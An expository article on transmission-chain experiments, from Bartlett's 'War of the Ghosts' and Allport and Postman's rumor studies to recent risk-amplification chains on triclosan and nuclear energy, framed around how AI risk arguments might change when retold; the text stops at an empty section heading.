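# How risk messages change when retold: transmission-chain experiments and AI risk arguments

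## What transmission chains are and what the first experiments found

A transmission chain is an experiment on how information changes as people pass it on. The experimenter gives a message to one person, who retells it to a second. The second person, who has never seen the original, retells that version to a third, and so on. The experimenter keeps a copy of every version. The party game Telephone, also called Chinese Whispers, works the same way. The German psychologist William Stern ran studies of this kind in 1902, and the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the procedure well known under the name serial reproduction. Psychologists have since used it with folk tales, rumors, drawings, news items and warnings.

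Researchers can use transmission chains to study any message that most of its audience hears second hand, including AI risk arguments. An AI risk argument gives premises for the conclusion that advanced AI could cause severe harm, and its full version may include definitions, conditions and estimates of likelihood. Someone who repeats it in conversation has to shorten it. The shorter version may no longer support the conclusion, and it may sound more or less frightening than the original. A transmission chain can test for both changes, although the early experiments used very different material.

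### An invented example

Experimenters call the original message the seed. Suppose the seed is a notice about a waterworks and three people retell it in turn.

| Version | Text | Negative statements | Positive statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | On Tuesday engineers found a crack in one of the four filters at the waterworks. They shut that filter off, and tests show that the water is safe. If a second filter failed, one home in fifty could have cloudy water for a day. A new filter arrives on Friday. | 2 | 3 |
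| First teller | Engineers found a crack in a filter at the waterworks. They shut it off and the water is safe, but if another one failed some homes could have cloudy water. | 2 | 2 |
| Second teller | There is a crack in a filter at the waterworks. The water is safe, but some homes could get dirty water. | 2 | 1 |
| Third teller | There is a crack at the waterworks and people could get dirty water. | 2 | 0 |

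By the third retelling, the tellers have dropped the day, the number of filters, the one-in-fifty figure and the condition that a second filter must fail first. Psychologists call this loss of detail leveling. Sharpening is the growing prominence of the few details that remain, such as the crack, which was one fact among many in the seed but makes up half of the last version. The second teller also changed "cloudy" to "dirty", perhaps because he expects a fault at a waterworks to foul the water. This is assimilation, the reshaping of a message to fit what the teller already expects or believes.

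The last version conveys more danger than the seed did. Amplification is a rise in the danger conveyed or perceived as a message is passed along, and attenuation is a fall. Leveling can lead to either, so a count of lost details does not show whether the danger conveyed has risen or fallen. For example, the third teller could have said that the waterworks is mending a filter and the water is safe, which is equally short but conveys almost no danger.

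One way to measure the danger in the content is the message signal, the share of negative statements among the positive and negative statements in a message. It is two out of five in the seed, or 40 percent, and rises to 50, 67 and finally 100 percent as the message is retold. The signal rises because the tellers drop the reassurances and keep the same two negative statements.

Message signal doesn't measure how alarming a message is to the person who receives it, which the experimenter can learn only by asking that person. Changing "cloudy" to "dirty" leaves the message signal the same but may worry a reader more. Someone who distrusts the water company may find even the seed alarming, while someone who has read a dozen such notices may not be worried by the last version. Alarm also doesn't track accuracy, because a teller who leaves out only the reassurances can frighten people more than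 the original did without saying anything false.

### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913 and described them most fully in his 1932 book *Remembering*. The best-known memory research at the time was by Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had memorized lists of nonsense syllables to study memory free of meaning. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett thought this was self-defeating because people remember by connecting new material with what they already know. He wanted to see how a story or design changes when it moves from one culture to another and takes on the receiving group's habits, a process his teacher William Rivers called conventionalization. Norbert Wiener, who later founded cybernetics, gave him the idea of using a chain of people. Bartlett (1932) reasoned that a rumor or story reaches its final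 form within a group through many people reacting one after another, so experiments on single individuals would miss part of the process.

Bartlett started his chains with folk stories, newspaper items, argumentative passages and pictures. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall (2002) reproduce his reasons for favoring folk stories: they travel quickly between groups, most subjects enjoy them, and he could choose stories from a society very unlike that of his readers, which he expected to change a lot. That choice made the changes easy to see, but it also makes the amount of change in his chains a poor guide to what happens to a message on a familiar subject.

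The most famous of the stories, "The War of the Ghosts", came from a collection that the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language. Two young men hunting seals meet a canoe of warriors. One goes with them to a fight upriver, hears that he has been shot, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story, and at sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Boas had smoothed the English, and Bartlett removed some details that he thought his British readers would find distasteful, so the text was already somewhat conventionalized before any subject saw it.

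Each subject read the story twice at normal speed and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later. In the serial version of the experiment, the next subject then read what the first had written and reproduced it after 15 to 30 minutes. Wagoner reprints one chain's successive versions of the death scene. In the first version, a black thing rushes from the man's mouth, and in the third it flies out. In the fourth, his soul flees, still black. The fifth teller drops the color, and the sixth replaces the soul with a spirit. The eighth writes only "His spirit left the world", and the ninth leaves out the spirit and has a companion assure the man that he will not die before he dies. Successive tellers turned a strange Kathlamet image into an ordinary English death through small changes, and each had no way of knowing that the previous teller had changed anything.

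Across his chains, Bartlett found that proper names and titles disappeared early, concrete incidents survived, and stories acquired a moral. When something puzzled his subjects, they either left it out or supplied a reason for it, which he called rationalization. Rationalization affected stories and arguments differently. Subjects who retold stories added explanatory links between events, while those who retold arguments dropped the links between the steps and kept a bare statement of conventional opinion. Some reversed the conclusion. The findings on arguments are the book's most suggestive evidence of how AI risk arguments might change when retold, though they rest on Bartlett's own reading of the chains, without measurements.

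Retelling sometimes made material more elaborate. One chain of drawings began with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl. The third person reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which then looked like a tail. Later subjects moved the tail down to where a tail belongs, added whiskers, and turned the old beak mark into a ribbon with a bow, until the drawing was recognizably a black cat. Like the death scene, the drawing changed toward a form that the group already knew. Bartlett also compared a chain of Indian subjects with a chain of English ones and found that each group gave the story its own character, with the Indian group elaborating more. Later theories of convergence try to explain this drift toward familiar forms.

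### One person remembering, many people retelling

In a companion procedure, repeated reproduction, Bartlett had the same person write out the same story repeatedly at lengthening intervals, in one case after ten years. Many of the same changes appeared. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", and more than half of the subjects had turned "canoes" into "boats" by their second attempt. Most of the distortion occurred in the first reproduction, which set the outline for the later ones. In his chapter on repeated reproduction, Bartlett acknowledged that the interval was hard to choose. Frequent attempts quickly fixed the story in one form, but with long gaps the changes might continue almost indefinitely, so he had probably recorded only part of an unfinished process.

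The two procedures differ in how easily a lost detail can be recovered. A person who leaves a detail out on Monday has still read the original and may remember it on Tuesday. In a chain, a detail that one teller leaves out is lost to everyone further down unless somebody guesses it. People do recover details when they are retested. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger (1992) tried to reconcile Bartlett's declining scores with older experiments in which people had recalled more on each successive test. They found that the interval between tests was the main reason for the disagreement. People improved when the tests were close together and forgot when the gaps were long.

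Bartlett believed that chains altered material more radically than repeated recall did, but he never compared the two under matched conditions. Roediger and colleagues (2014) did so in *Bartlett revisited*, using lists of related words. Each list in this kind of test omits one word that is closely related to all the others. For example, a list might contain "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". People often recall the missing word as if they had read it. The number of words recalled correctly held steady when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. People recalled the missing word at a steady rate in both conditions.

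So the false item came to make up a larger share of what people reported because the true items around it were disappearing, not because it appeared more often. With invented numbers, one false word is 9 percent of a list of eleven words and 20 percent of a list of five. The waterworks notice changed in the same way, with the danger coming to fill the message as the reassurances were dropped. The experiment supports Bartlett's general ranking of the two procedures, but word lists have no plot, argument or stakes, so it does not show how large the gap would be for a story or a warning.

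### How well Bartlett's findings have held up

Bartlett's method was informal by present standards. He announced that the book would contain no statistics, and he seldom counted anything. Instead, he printed selected chains in full and commented on the changes. He thought it an advantage to know his subjects beforehand, and his instructions put little stress on accuracy because he thought people rarely aim for it in daily life. The memory researcher Henry Roediger complained in 1997 that "not one true experiment appears in the book", since Bartlett never varied one condition while holding the rest constant. Wagoner replies that psychologists of the 1910s commonly worked from single cases, and that readers can check Bartlett's interpretation against the full texts, which they could not do with a table of averages. Both have a point. The printed chains show that a certain change can occur and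 the steps by which it did, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because Bartlett chose which chains to print.

Researchers also criticized Bartlett's loose instructions. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure they remembered and found few errors in their accounts of "The War of the Ghosts". They concluded that Bartlett's subjects had been filling gaps to produce a complete story, and that this was invention rather than memory. Wagoner points out that the result owed much to the design, because the subjects wrote immediately after hearing the story and the experimenters counted only extreme departures from the text as errors. They did not count omissions or changes such as "boats" for "canoes".

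Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed the original procedure more closely, testing people after 15 minutes, after a week and, if they could still be reached, after six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and a growing proportion of what they did report was distorted. At the long delays they also added material that was not in the story. Some participants had strict instructions and others loose ones, but according to Wagoner the difference between the groups had disappeared by the second test, a week later, which counts against Gauld and Stephenson. The six-month figures should be treated with a little caution because the people who returned may not be typical of those who began.

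Bergman and Roediger presented their study as the first successful replication of the repeated-recall experiments. Wagoner objects that psychologists had replicated and extended Bartlett's work from the 1930s onward, and that later researchers had forgotten that work. They disagree partly because they count different kinds of study. Many of the older studies Wagoner lists used chains, while Bergman and Roediger tested the same people's memory over time. The most useful chain study for judging how far Bartlett's results extend is one by I. H. Paul from 1959. Paul wrote a version of "The War of the Ghosts" with the missing connections filled in, and a separate story about secretaries with familiar characters and events. People reproduced the connected version more accurately than the original, and the story about secretaries most accurately of all. Some of the distortion in Bartlett's chains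 therefore came from the strangeness of his text. A clearly connected message about something familiar should change less. Many warnings are like that, but an argument about a technology that nobody has built yet may not be.

In 1949, T. H. G. Ward had people copy coin designs in a chain and compared the results with real coins. The changes resembled those that coin makers in Macedonia had introduced between the fourth and first centuries BC, but Bartlett himself suspected that luck had played a part.

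Textbooks have stated Bartlett's thesis more strongly than his evidence supports. Ost and Costall collected passages that credit him with showing that memory is inherently unreliable, and they hold Bartlett partly to blame, since he wrote in places that remembering is hardly ever really exact. But he also described people with remarkably precise recall, such as Swazi herdsmen who remembered their cattle in detail. This was consistent with his theory, which held that material should persist more or less unchanged if it fits what a person already knows well. Late in life he said that he had never called literal recall impossible, only that it needed special conditions. Ost and Costall think his experiments support the modest claim that people reconstruct what they remember more than psychologists had generally admitted.

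### Allport and Postman's rumor experiments

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used transmission chains to study rumor in the 1940s, when the Second World War had made it a practical concern, and published their results in *The Psychology of Rumor* in 1947. They borrowed the terms leveling, sharpening and assimilation from Gestalt psychology. In their experiments, one person looked at a detailed picture and described it aloud to a second person who could not see it. The second person then told a third, and so on down the chain. Bartlett's participants had written their versions instead. About 70 percent of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings, and the accounts became shorter and easier to tell.

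That figure has become the best-known number in the literature on rumor, but it measures only leveling. It does not measure what share of the surviving details were wrong or whether the accounts had become more alarming. It also depends on how many details the first description contained and on what the experimenters counted as one detail, because a description that lists many minor features of a picture has more details to lose.

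The best-known picture shows the inside of a subway car. Several passengers are seated, and two men are standing, one Black and one white. The white man has a razor. One chain that Wagoner quotes ended with a New York train bound for two different streets, a Jewish woman with "a baby or a dog", and a Black man with a razor in his hand. The last teller added that "nothing much happens". The razor stayed in the story but moved from the white man to the Black man, and the teller still presented the scene as uneventful, so content and alarm need to be measured separately.

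According to Wagoner, tellers always kept the razor. They often made the Black man more prominent, turning him into four or several people or making him the size of a "gigantic statue". In more than half of the chains that began with this picture, a teller at some point moved the razor from the white man to the Black man. Allport and Postman interpreted this as assimilation to a prejudice then common in the United States, that Black men carried razors and used them in quarrels.

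The result shows that a chain of people can produce an accusation that was absent from the seed, and can do so often. Only the first person in each chain looked at the picture, so the result does not show that anyone who looked at it saw or remembered the razor in the wrong hand. Further along, a description may have shrunk to two men standing in a train and a razor, leaving the next teller to guess who held it. Prejudice may well have guided that guess, but guessing is different from a change in a witness's memory, and the total for whole chains does not separate the two. It also does not separate prejudice from simple confusion between two standing figures. To do that, an experimenter would also need to run chains that began with the razor in the Black man's possession and count how often it moved to the other man.

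Later writers lost this distinction. In *Cite unseen* (1987), Treadway and McCloskey documented distortions of the rumor study in the literature on eyewitness testimony. In *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), they noted that researchers had widely cited the study as evidence that racial stereotypes can make eyewitnesses misperceive or misremember an event, and that this claim rested on inaccurate accounts of what Allport and Postman had done. The distinction matters in court because witnesses normally testify to what they saw themselves. Macmillan's textbook caption *Spreading Rumors* contains a milder form of the error. It describes the retelling correctly but then says that people's "memories of the event" came to fit the stereotype. Most of those people had no memory of the picture because they had only heard someone describe it.

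### What a linear chain controls and what it leaves out

A linear chain lets the experimenter know exactly what each person received. Nobody hears a second source and every version is on record, so the experimenter can trace a change to the teller who made it. Running several chains from the same seed shows whether a change recurs or was one person's quirk, and altering a single feature of the seed shows whether that feature makes a difference. But the design also removes much of what people do with messages in ordinary life. Each participant must pass the message on to a listener the experimenter has picked, whereas outside the laboratory most people who hear something never repeat it, and those who do choose whom to tell. In a strict chain, nobody can go back to the source, hear the same story from two friends, or learn that it was false. Bartlett conceded that writing out a story one has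 read is "a very different matter" from telling it to listeners, because the listeners do most to shape the telling. He also thought that subjects take more care than usual in an experiment, while the conditions strongly favor abbreviation. If so, a chain could overestimate or underestimate how much messages change in everyday talk, and only observation of rumors in the field can settle which.

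## Experiments that passed risk messages from person to person

Bartlett, Allport and Postman tracked the words of a message but did not measure whether people further down a chain came to see something as more dangerous. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured both. They wanted experimental evidence on the social amplification of risk framework, a 1988 account of how people, media and institutions strengthen or weaken the public's sense of danger. Risk researchers had widely accepted the framework but rarely tested it.

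### Ten-person chains about triclosan

Triclosan is an antibacterial agent in some cosmetics and other everyday products, and its safety is controversial. Only one participant had heard of it, and that person could not answer basic questions about it.

In April 2013 Moussaïd and colleagues invited 12 people to each of 15 sessions. Some did not turn up, so the chains had 7 to 12 members, and the analysis covers at most the first ten. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results for triclosan, including a Wikipedia entry, a Greenpeace text and one from a cosmetics trade association. An experimenter then shut down the computer and brought in the second person, and the two discussed triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person talked to the third, and so on. Unlike Bartlett's readers, the listeners could ask questions, which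 made the chains more like ordinary conversation. Studying such conversation is unusual in research on risk. According to the dissertation *Making sense of risk together*, researchers often reduce it to a yes-or-no variable.

The researchers transcribed the conversations and identified 61 units of information, such as a finding about cancer in mice. In the chain they describe most fully, the first conversation contained 30 units. Thirteen of these came up in the second conversation and only three in the last, all distorted by then. People in the chain added seven new units, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions, after which a unit had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. Personal anecdotes, side effects and facts about where triclosan occurs disappeared at similar rates.

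The chains also seemed to diverge. One came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. The researchers compared pairs of chains by calculating the share of units in one message that were missing from the other at the same position. The average rose from 53 percent at the first position to 87 percent at the tenth. But short messages overlap less than long ones by chance. If two people each picked 30 of the 61 units at random, about 51 percent of one person's units would be missing from the other's list, compared with about 92 percent if each picked five. The chain described above shrank from 30 units to five, so leveling could account for most of the apparent divergence.

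Two coders also marked each sentence spoken by the person passing on the information as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Negative and positive statements both became rarer, but the positive ones declined faster. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth conversation contained about 24 percent as many negative statements as the first and about 11 percent as many positive ones. The message signal therefore rose even though people made fewer negative statements.

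The six articles were themselves mostly negative. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, later coded them and found a message signal of 0.81, or about four negative statements for every positive one. The triclosan chains therefore show a one-sided message becoming more one-sided, but they cannot show what would happen to a balanced one.

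Most participants made the message more negative, but some made it more positive. Those who rated triclosan as more dangerous tended to keep more of the negative statements relative to the positive ones, although the correlation was weak, at 0.25. They gave that rating after hearing the message and passing it on, so the correlation does not show that the opinion came first. Popovic and colleagues have better evidence because they asked for people's opinions before showing them the articles. Those who were more concerned at the start tended to write more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29.

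### The influence equation

Moussaïd and colleagues also asked how far a message changed the mind of the person who received it. Participants rated danger by marking a line that ran from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous". The researchers described the change with a simple equation, which Popovic and colleagues write as

C − C₀ = α(s − C₀)

C₀ is the person's level of concern before the message arrives (the prior), C is the level afterwards, and s is the message signal. All three run from 0 to 1. The influence factor, α, is the fraction of the gap between C₀ and s that the person closes, so someone with an α of 0 ignores the message and someone with an α of 1 adopts it completely. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated α at 0.45.

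Suppose a woman starts with a concern of 0.30 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative. Her concern rises by 0.45 of the 0.50 gap, or 0.225, to 0.525. If a man who starts at 0.95 hears the same message, his concern falls slightly, to about 0.88, because the message is less alarming than what he already believed.

The line the researchers fitted to their data was 0.45 times the gap minus 0.14, and the equation simplifies it by leaving out the 0.14. With the 0.14 included, the woman's concern rises only to 0.385, and a message has to exceed someone's prior by about 0.31 before that person's concern rises at all.

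One possible reason for the 0.14 is how the researchers measured the prior. Because hardly anyone knew what triclosan was, they asked participants beforehand about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, and afterwards about triclosan. A participant who thought triclosan less dangerous than the average chemical would appear to have become less worried, even if the conversation had no effect. Also, a message with 80 percent negative statements doesn't necessarily convey a danger of 0.80, because four complaints about a smell count the same as four reports of deaths.

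The correlation of 0.55 between the gap and the change in concern is also partly an artifact, because both are calculated by subtracting the prior. If someone accidentally marks the line too low at the start, both the gap and the change will be too large. People probably did move toward the messages they heard, but 0.45 is a rough figure from one experiment and may not apply to people in general.

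Moussaïd and colleagues concluded that the chains preserved the perception of risk more faithfully than the content. This is true in a limited sense, because listeners still responded to whether a message was alarming or reassuring after most of its facts had gone. But the comparison sets 61 facts against a single number, which can stay the same even if tellers replace every statement behind it. The number also changed, since the message signal rose. Their computer simulations, which repeat the equation over many retellings, produce much more extreme results than the ten-person chains did.

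### Nuclear energy and food additives

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, examined whether the kind of danger matters by comparing food additives with nuclear energy. Nuclear energy is a standard example of a dread risk, a danger that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Participants found it more worrying, with an average concern of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for additives. However, the questions were not quite parallel. For nuclear energy, participants imagined a new plant under construction near their home, while for additives they imagined reading that additive use in their country had increased.

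The study had 154 participants in 14 chains, seven on each topic. They took part online and wrote messages instead of talking. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, which the researchers had balanced to contain 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain had eight positions but forked at the sixth. Two people at that position read the fifth person's message, and one of them also read the original articles. Each began a separate branch that ran to the eighth position, so each chain had 11 members.

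Unlike the triclosan chains, these started with equal numbers of harms and benefits, but the harms may have carried more weight. The nuclear articles set the Chernobyl disaster and thyroid lumps in children near Fukushima against clean electricity, jobs and tax revenue, so a careful reader could finish them more worried than reassured.

On average, the messages about nuclear energy were 74 percent negative and those about food additives 65 percent. The negative share rose significantly from position to position in the nuclear chains but not in the additive chains. The additive average was still well above the 50 percent in the articles, so much of that shift may have come in the first few messages.

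Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity rises faster for high-dread topics, but their own test does not support this. A significant rise in one group and a nonsignificant rise in the other do not show that the two rises differ. That would require a significant interaction between topic and position in the chain, and the interaction was far from significant (p = 0.622). The results do suggest that people wrote more negatively overall about nuclear energy, the high-dread topic.

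Even the overall difference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 implies. Jagiello and Hills analyzed the 154 messages as if they were independent. But if the second person in a chain leaves out the reassurances, the nine people who follow all inherit a more negative text, so one person's choice affects ten data points. The analysis should have accounted for the fact that the experiment had only seven separate chains per topic. The published degrees of freedom, which depend on the numbers of observations and groups, also do not fit a design with 154 messages in 22 groups, so the exact p-values are doubtful.

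The experiment also used only one high-dread topic, nuclear power, and one low-dread topic, food additives, so other differences between the two could explain the results. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge this and add that participants had probably already heard plenty about both subjects. They suggest that future researchers invent risks that differ in how much dread they provoke.

The best predictor of how negative a message was in tone was the message its writer had received. When the incoming message was 10 percentage points more negative, the outgoing one was nearly 6 points more negative on average. People who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages and changed their minds less. Knowledge may protect people from alarming messages, as the authors suggest, but the researchers did not assign participants different levels of knowledge. The top of the knowledge scale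 for nuclear energy described someone studying physics or a related science, and such people may like nuclear power for other reasons.

Participants' ratings of the danger rose by 0.13 on average, with no reliable difference between the topics, even though the messages about nuclear energy were more negative.

These ratings can also be used to roughly check the influence equation. If the equation held exactly, the regression coefficients for the incoming message and the prior would be equal in size and opposite in sign. Jagiello and Hills found 0.450 for the message and −0.505 for the prior across both topics, which is close to the 0.45 from the triclosan chains. For nuclear energy alone, the coefficients were 0.306 and −0.580, which fit the equation much worse. Random error in the first rating would make the coefficient for the prior more negative, as it would in the triclosan study.

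### Whether the original articles restored the balance

The fork tested whether reading the original articles would undo the effects of retelling. Reading them largely restored accuracy. At the sixth position, the distortion rate was 61 percent among people who saw only the previous message and 20 percent among those who also read the articles. Those who read the articles also added more new statements, at a rate of 78 percent compared with 41 percent.

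In the nuclear chains, people at the sixth position wrote more negative messages than people at the first, whether or not they had read the articles. The two branches did not differ reliably (p = 0.157). In the additive chains, the researchers found no reliable differences in negativity between the first position and either branch, or between the branches.

A p-value of 0.157 does not show that the articles had no effect, although Jagiello and Hills described re-exposure as ineffective at reducing bias. The comparison used seven messages in each branch, and an experiment that small will usually miss any difference below about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The reported tests also suggest that people who read the articles wrote messages somewhat closer to the original balance. The evidence is compatible with either no correction of the negativity or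 a moderate correction.

A more secure result comes from comparing people who read the articles at the first position with those who read them at the sixth. Those at the sixth position also had a retold message, and they wrote more negatively (p = 0.004). The retold message apparently influenced them even though they had read the source. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people give more weight to what a peer has written and then look for facts in the articles that confirm it.

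This falls short of showing that retold risk messages are hard to correct. A correction normally tells people that a particular claim is wrong and what is true instead. Nobody told these participants that the message they had received was wrong or one-sided. They only received more to read, and they made far fewer factual errors when they did. The share of negative statements is also a poor measure of whether someone needs correcting.

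The University of Warwick made much stronger claims when it announced the study in June 2018, in a press release titled *Bad news becomes hysteria in crowds, new research shows*.

| Claim in the press release | What the experiment involved or found |
|---|---|
| The findings concern news about terrorism, disease outbreaks, natural disasters and other threats. | The topics were nuclear energy and food additives. |
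| Stories about dreaded topics became more negative in every chain. | Negativity rose on average across the seven nuclear chains. The additive chains showed no reliable rise. |
| The original facts had virtually no effect on people's negative outlook. | Distortion fell from 61 to 20 percent. The test of negativity used seven chains and was inconclusive. |
| The more people share information, the more it resists correction. | The articles came back only at the sixth position, so nobody could compare early correction with late correction. |
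| News becomes hysterical as people pass it on. | The researchers counted negative statements and asked people to rate the danger. |

The fourth claim is the most likely to mislead people who write warnings, because it implies that correction becomes hopeless after enough retellings. To test it, an experimenter would have to reintroduce the articles at different points in different chains. The university also left out the fall in distortion. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* reported both that fall and the lack of effect on negativity.

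### Acute stress and the first retelling

Popovic and colleagues studied one link of a chain to test whether stress changes how a person responds to information about a risk and what message they pass on. They recruited 146 people and analyzed the results of 141. About half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, in which they argued for three minutes that they were right for a job and then counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, all in front of two interviewers in white coats. The others made notes about a job and counted down silently in ones. Everyone then read the six triclosan articles and had 17 minutes to write a message about triclosan for another participant.

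This time the researchers asked about triclosan itself both before and after the reading, which removed one of the main problems with the earlier study. Concern in the control group rose from 0.26 to 0.50. The articles had a signal of 0.81, which was 0.55 above the group's initial concern. People closed 0.23 of that gap, which gives an α of 0.43. In the stressed group, concern rose only from 0.33 to 0.44, and α was 0.23.

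The difference between the two groups' changes in concern was statistically reliable (p = 0.001). The values of α are less precise, because the researchers calculated them from group averages and gave no margin of error. The control group's 0.43 is also weaker evidence of replication than its closeness to the earlier 0.45 suggests, because 0.45 was the slope of a line that also included the −0.14. The full line would have predicted a rise of only 0.11 in the control group, less than half of what occurred.

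People whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more became less worried by the articles, but those who said they felt more stressed when they rated triclosan tended to be more concerned about it. Popovic and colleagues think cortisol may help people calm down after a threat by drawing their attention away from negative information. They caution that the stress in their experiment had nothing to do with triclosan. If the risk itself causes the stress, as news of an epidemic might, people could pay more attention to the bad news. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that a frightening warning will make its audience harder to alarm.

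The stressed participants' messages were less negative than the control group's. Negative statements made up 37 percent of the stressed group's sentences, compared with 43 percent of the control group's and 36 percent of the articles'. Positive statements made up 14 percent of the stressed group's sentences, 13 percent of the control group's and 9 percent of the articles'. Both kinds were more common in the messages than in the articles because people left out neutral material.

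Whether this first retelling amplified the danger depends on whether neutral sentences are counted. As a share of all sentences, negative statements increased in the control group. But the message signal, which ignores neutral sentences, fell slightly when calculated from these averages, from about 0.81 in the articles to 0.77 in the control group's messages and 0.73 in the stressed group's. By this measure, even the control group's messages were slightly less one-sided than the articles. Popovic and colleagues suggest that stress can reduce social amplification, as their title states, but they did not measure how the messages affected readers, and the effect of stress on a whole chain is still untested.

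### Null results and other risk experiments

Almost nobody in the triclosan chains had a prior opinion about the subject. *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers* (Giese, Neth and colleagues, 2020) studied people who did. The team included Moussaïd and Gaissmaier from the triclosan study, so this was not a test by skeptical rivals. From 1,859 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they selected 208 with negative attitudes toward flu vaccination and 221 with positive ones, then put them into three-person chains, some like-minded and some mixed.

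In *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers*, the researchers expected anti-vaccine attitudes to grow stronger as people communicated, but found no sign of this. Like-minded groups were no more extreme in their arguments than mixed ones. According to the paper's published highlights, the arguments people shared depended on their prior attitudes and not on the arguments they had received. The University of Konstanz concluded that health campaigns should concentrate on people who are still undecided.

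As in the earlier studies, people passed on what fitted their existing views. But in the triclosan and nuclear chains the incoming message also changed what people thought, whereas here it seems to have had little influence, which would put α in the equation close to zero. Prior opinions are the most obvious explanation, though the experiments differed in other ways. The flu chains also had only three people, which *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes as a standard length. Jagiello and Hills found higher negativity from the fifth position onward than in the first four, so a three-person chain might end before a slow rise in negativity became visible.

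The registered protocol *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* describes a plan to use 64 four-person chains to test whether information about COVID-19 survives retelling better when it comes from a prestigious person. This newer work may help settle whether the source of a message matters as well as its content.

Network experiments suggest that alarm doesn't always spread better than reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbors "safe" or "danger" signals, and only some of them knew whether a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports a later experiment with repeated rounds, in which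 false reassurance reached more people than true warnings in the first round but fewer after that. Unlike people in a transmission chain, these participants sent ready-made signals, so they did not have to remember or reword anything, and they could choose to send nothing.

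## Which kinds of content survive retelling

The experiments on triclosan and nuclear energy compared negative statements with positive ones, but a negative statement may survive retelling because it warns of a danger, disgusts people or describes a quarrel between neighbors. To separate these reasons, psychologists write stories that differ in one kind of content and count what reaches the end of the chain. They use the term "content bias" for a tendency to remember, believe or pass on some kinds of content more than others.

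### Four stages of a retelling

Someone who repeats a warning has usually chosen to listen to it, believed it to some degree, remembered it and decided it was worth telling. A content bias can act at any of these stages, but most chain experiments mainly test memory, because participants do not choose what they read or whether to repeat it.

Eriksson and Coultas made this criticism in 2014 and proposed studying receiving, remembering and passing on separately. In *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (2022), Stubbersfield used the same division to review the research. He treats belief as something that makes people more receptive to a message. Treating belief separately is clearer, because people listen to claims they reject and sometimes repeat claims they doubt.

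Eriksson and Coultas used urban legends to test the effect of disgust at each of their three stages. Given a set of headlines, people tended to choose the more disgusting legends to read. When people retold legends from memory in a chain, the more disgusting versions survived better. People also preferred to pass the disgusting ones on. But in 2016, Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra found no memory advantage for disgust among Indian participants, who preferred to share stories that evoked happiness or surprise. Americans again preferred to share the disgusting ones. Stubbersfield points out that neither study considered whom people imagined telling, which could matter because someone might tell a brother about maggots in a burger but not a new colleague.

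### What people remember

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) compared stories about social interactions with stories about other things. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (Little and Dunstone, 2025) describes four kinds of story. One had no characters and described how parts of the physical environment affected each other, such as global warming causing forest fires. Another had a single character dealing with the environment. The other two had several characters, who did something ordinary in one, such as asking for directions, and something scandalous in the other.

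Participants reproduced the stories about interactions between people more accurately than the others. Adding scandal did not improve accuracy, and neither did having only a single character. The advantage for stories about interactions remained when the researchers controlled for how coherent each story was. Stubbersfield reports that Aarøe and Petersen later found a similar advantage for social content in political information, and that McGuigan and Cubillo found one among children in a more natural setting.

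This evidence suggests that listeners would remember an account of two researchers falling out over an AI system better than an explanation of how that system might come to pursue the wrong goal. The account resembles the social stories, while the explanation resembles the forest-fire story.

*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) is the largest test of negative content. It used 92 chains of four people, compared with 14 or 15 chains in the experiments on nuclear energy and triclosan. Each chain began with a story that contained clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. Negative events survived better than positive ones, and tellers increasingly gave the ambiguous events a negative meaning.

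The loss of reassurances in the triclosan chains is one way retelling can amplify a risk message. The ambiguous events show another, because tellers turned them into bad news. A message could therefore become more negative even if it contained no reassurances to lose.

In chains that kept more of the negative events, participants also tended to interpret the ambiguous events more negatively. Bebbington and colleagues take this as a sign of one general negativity bias. Context could also explain it, because someone reading a story that still contains its negative events has good reason to interpret an ambiguous event as negative too.

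The researchers had used videos to raise or lower participants' anxiety and expected the anxious ones to pass on more negative material, but found no such effect. In Cognition and Culture's journal-club discussion *The sky is falling* (2017), Thomas Müller noted that the experiment had no group whose anxiety was left alone and no neutral events. Without neutral events, it cannot show whether positive events also survive better than neutral ones. Piers Kelly wondered whether the result would hold for a story that participants believed to be true, since fiction needs problems to be interesting and a factual report does not. Age may also matter, since older adults remembered positive material better in several experiments that Stubbersfield cites.

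### What people believe

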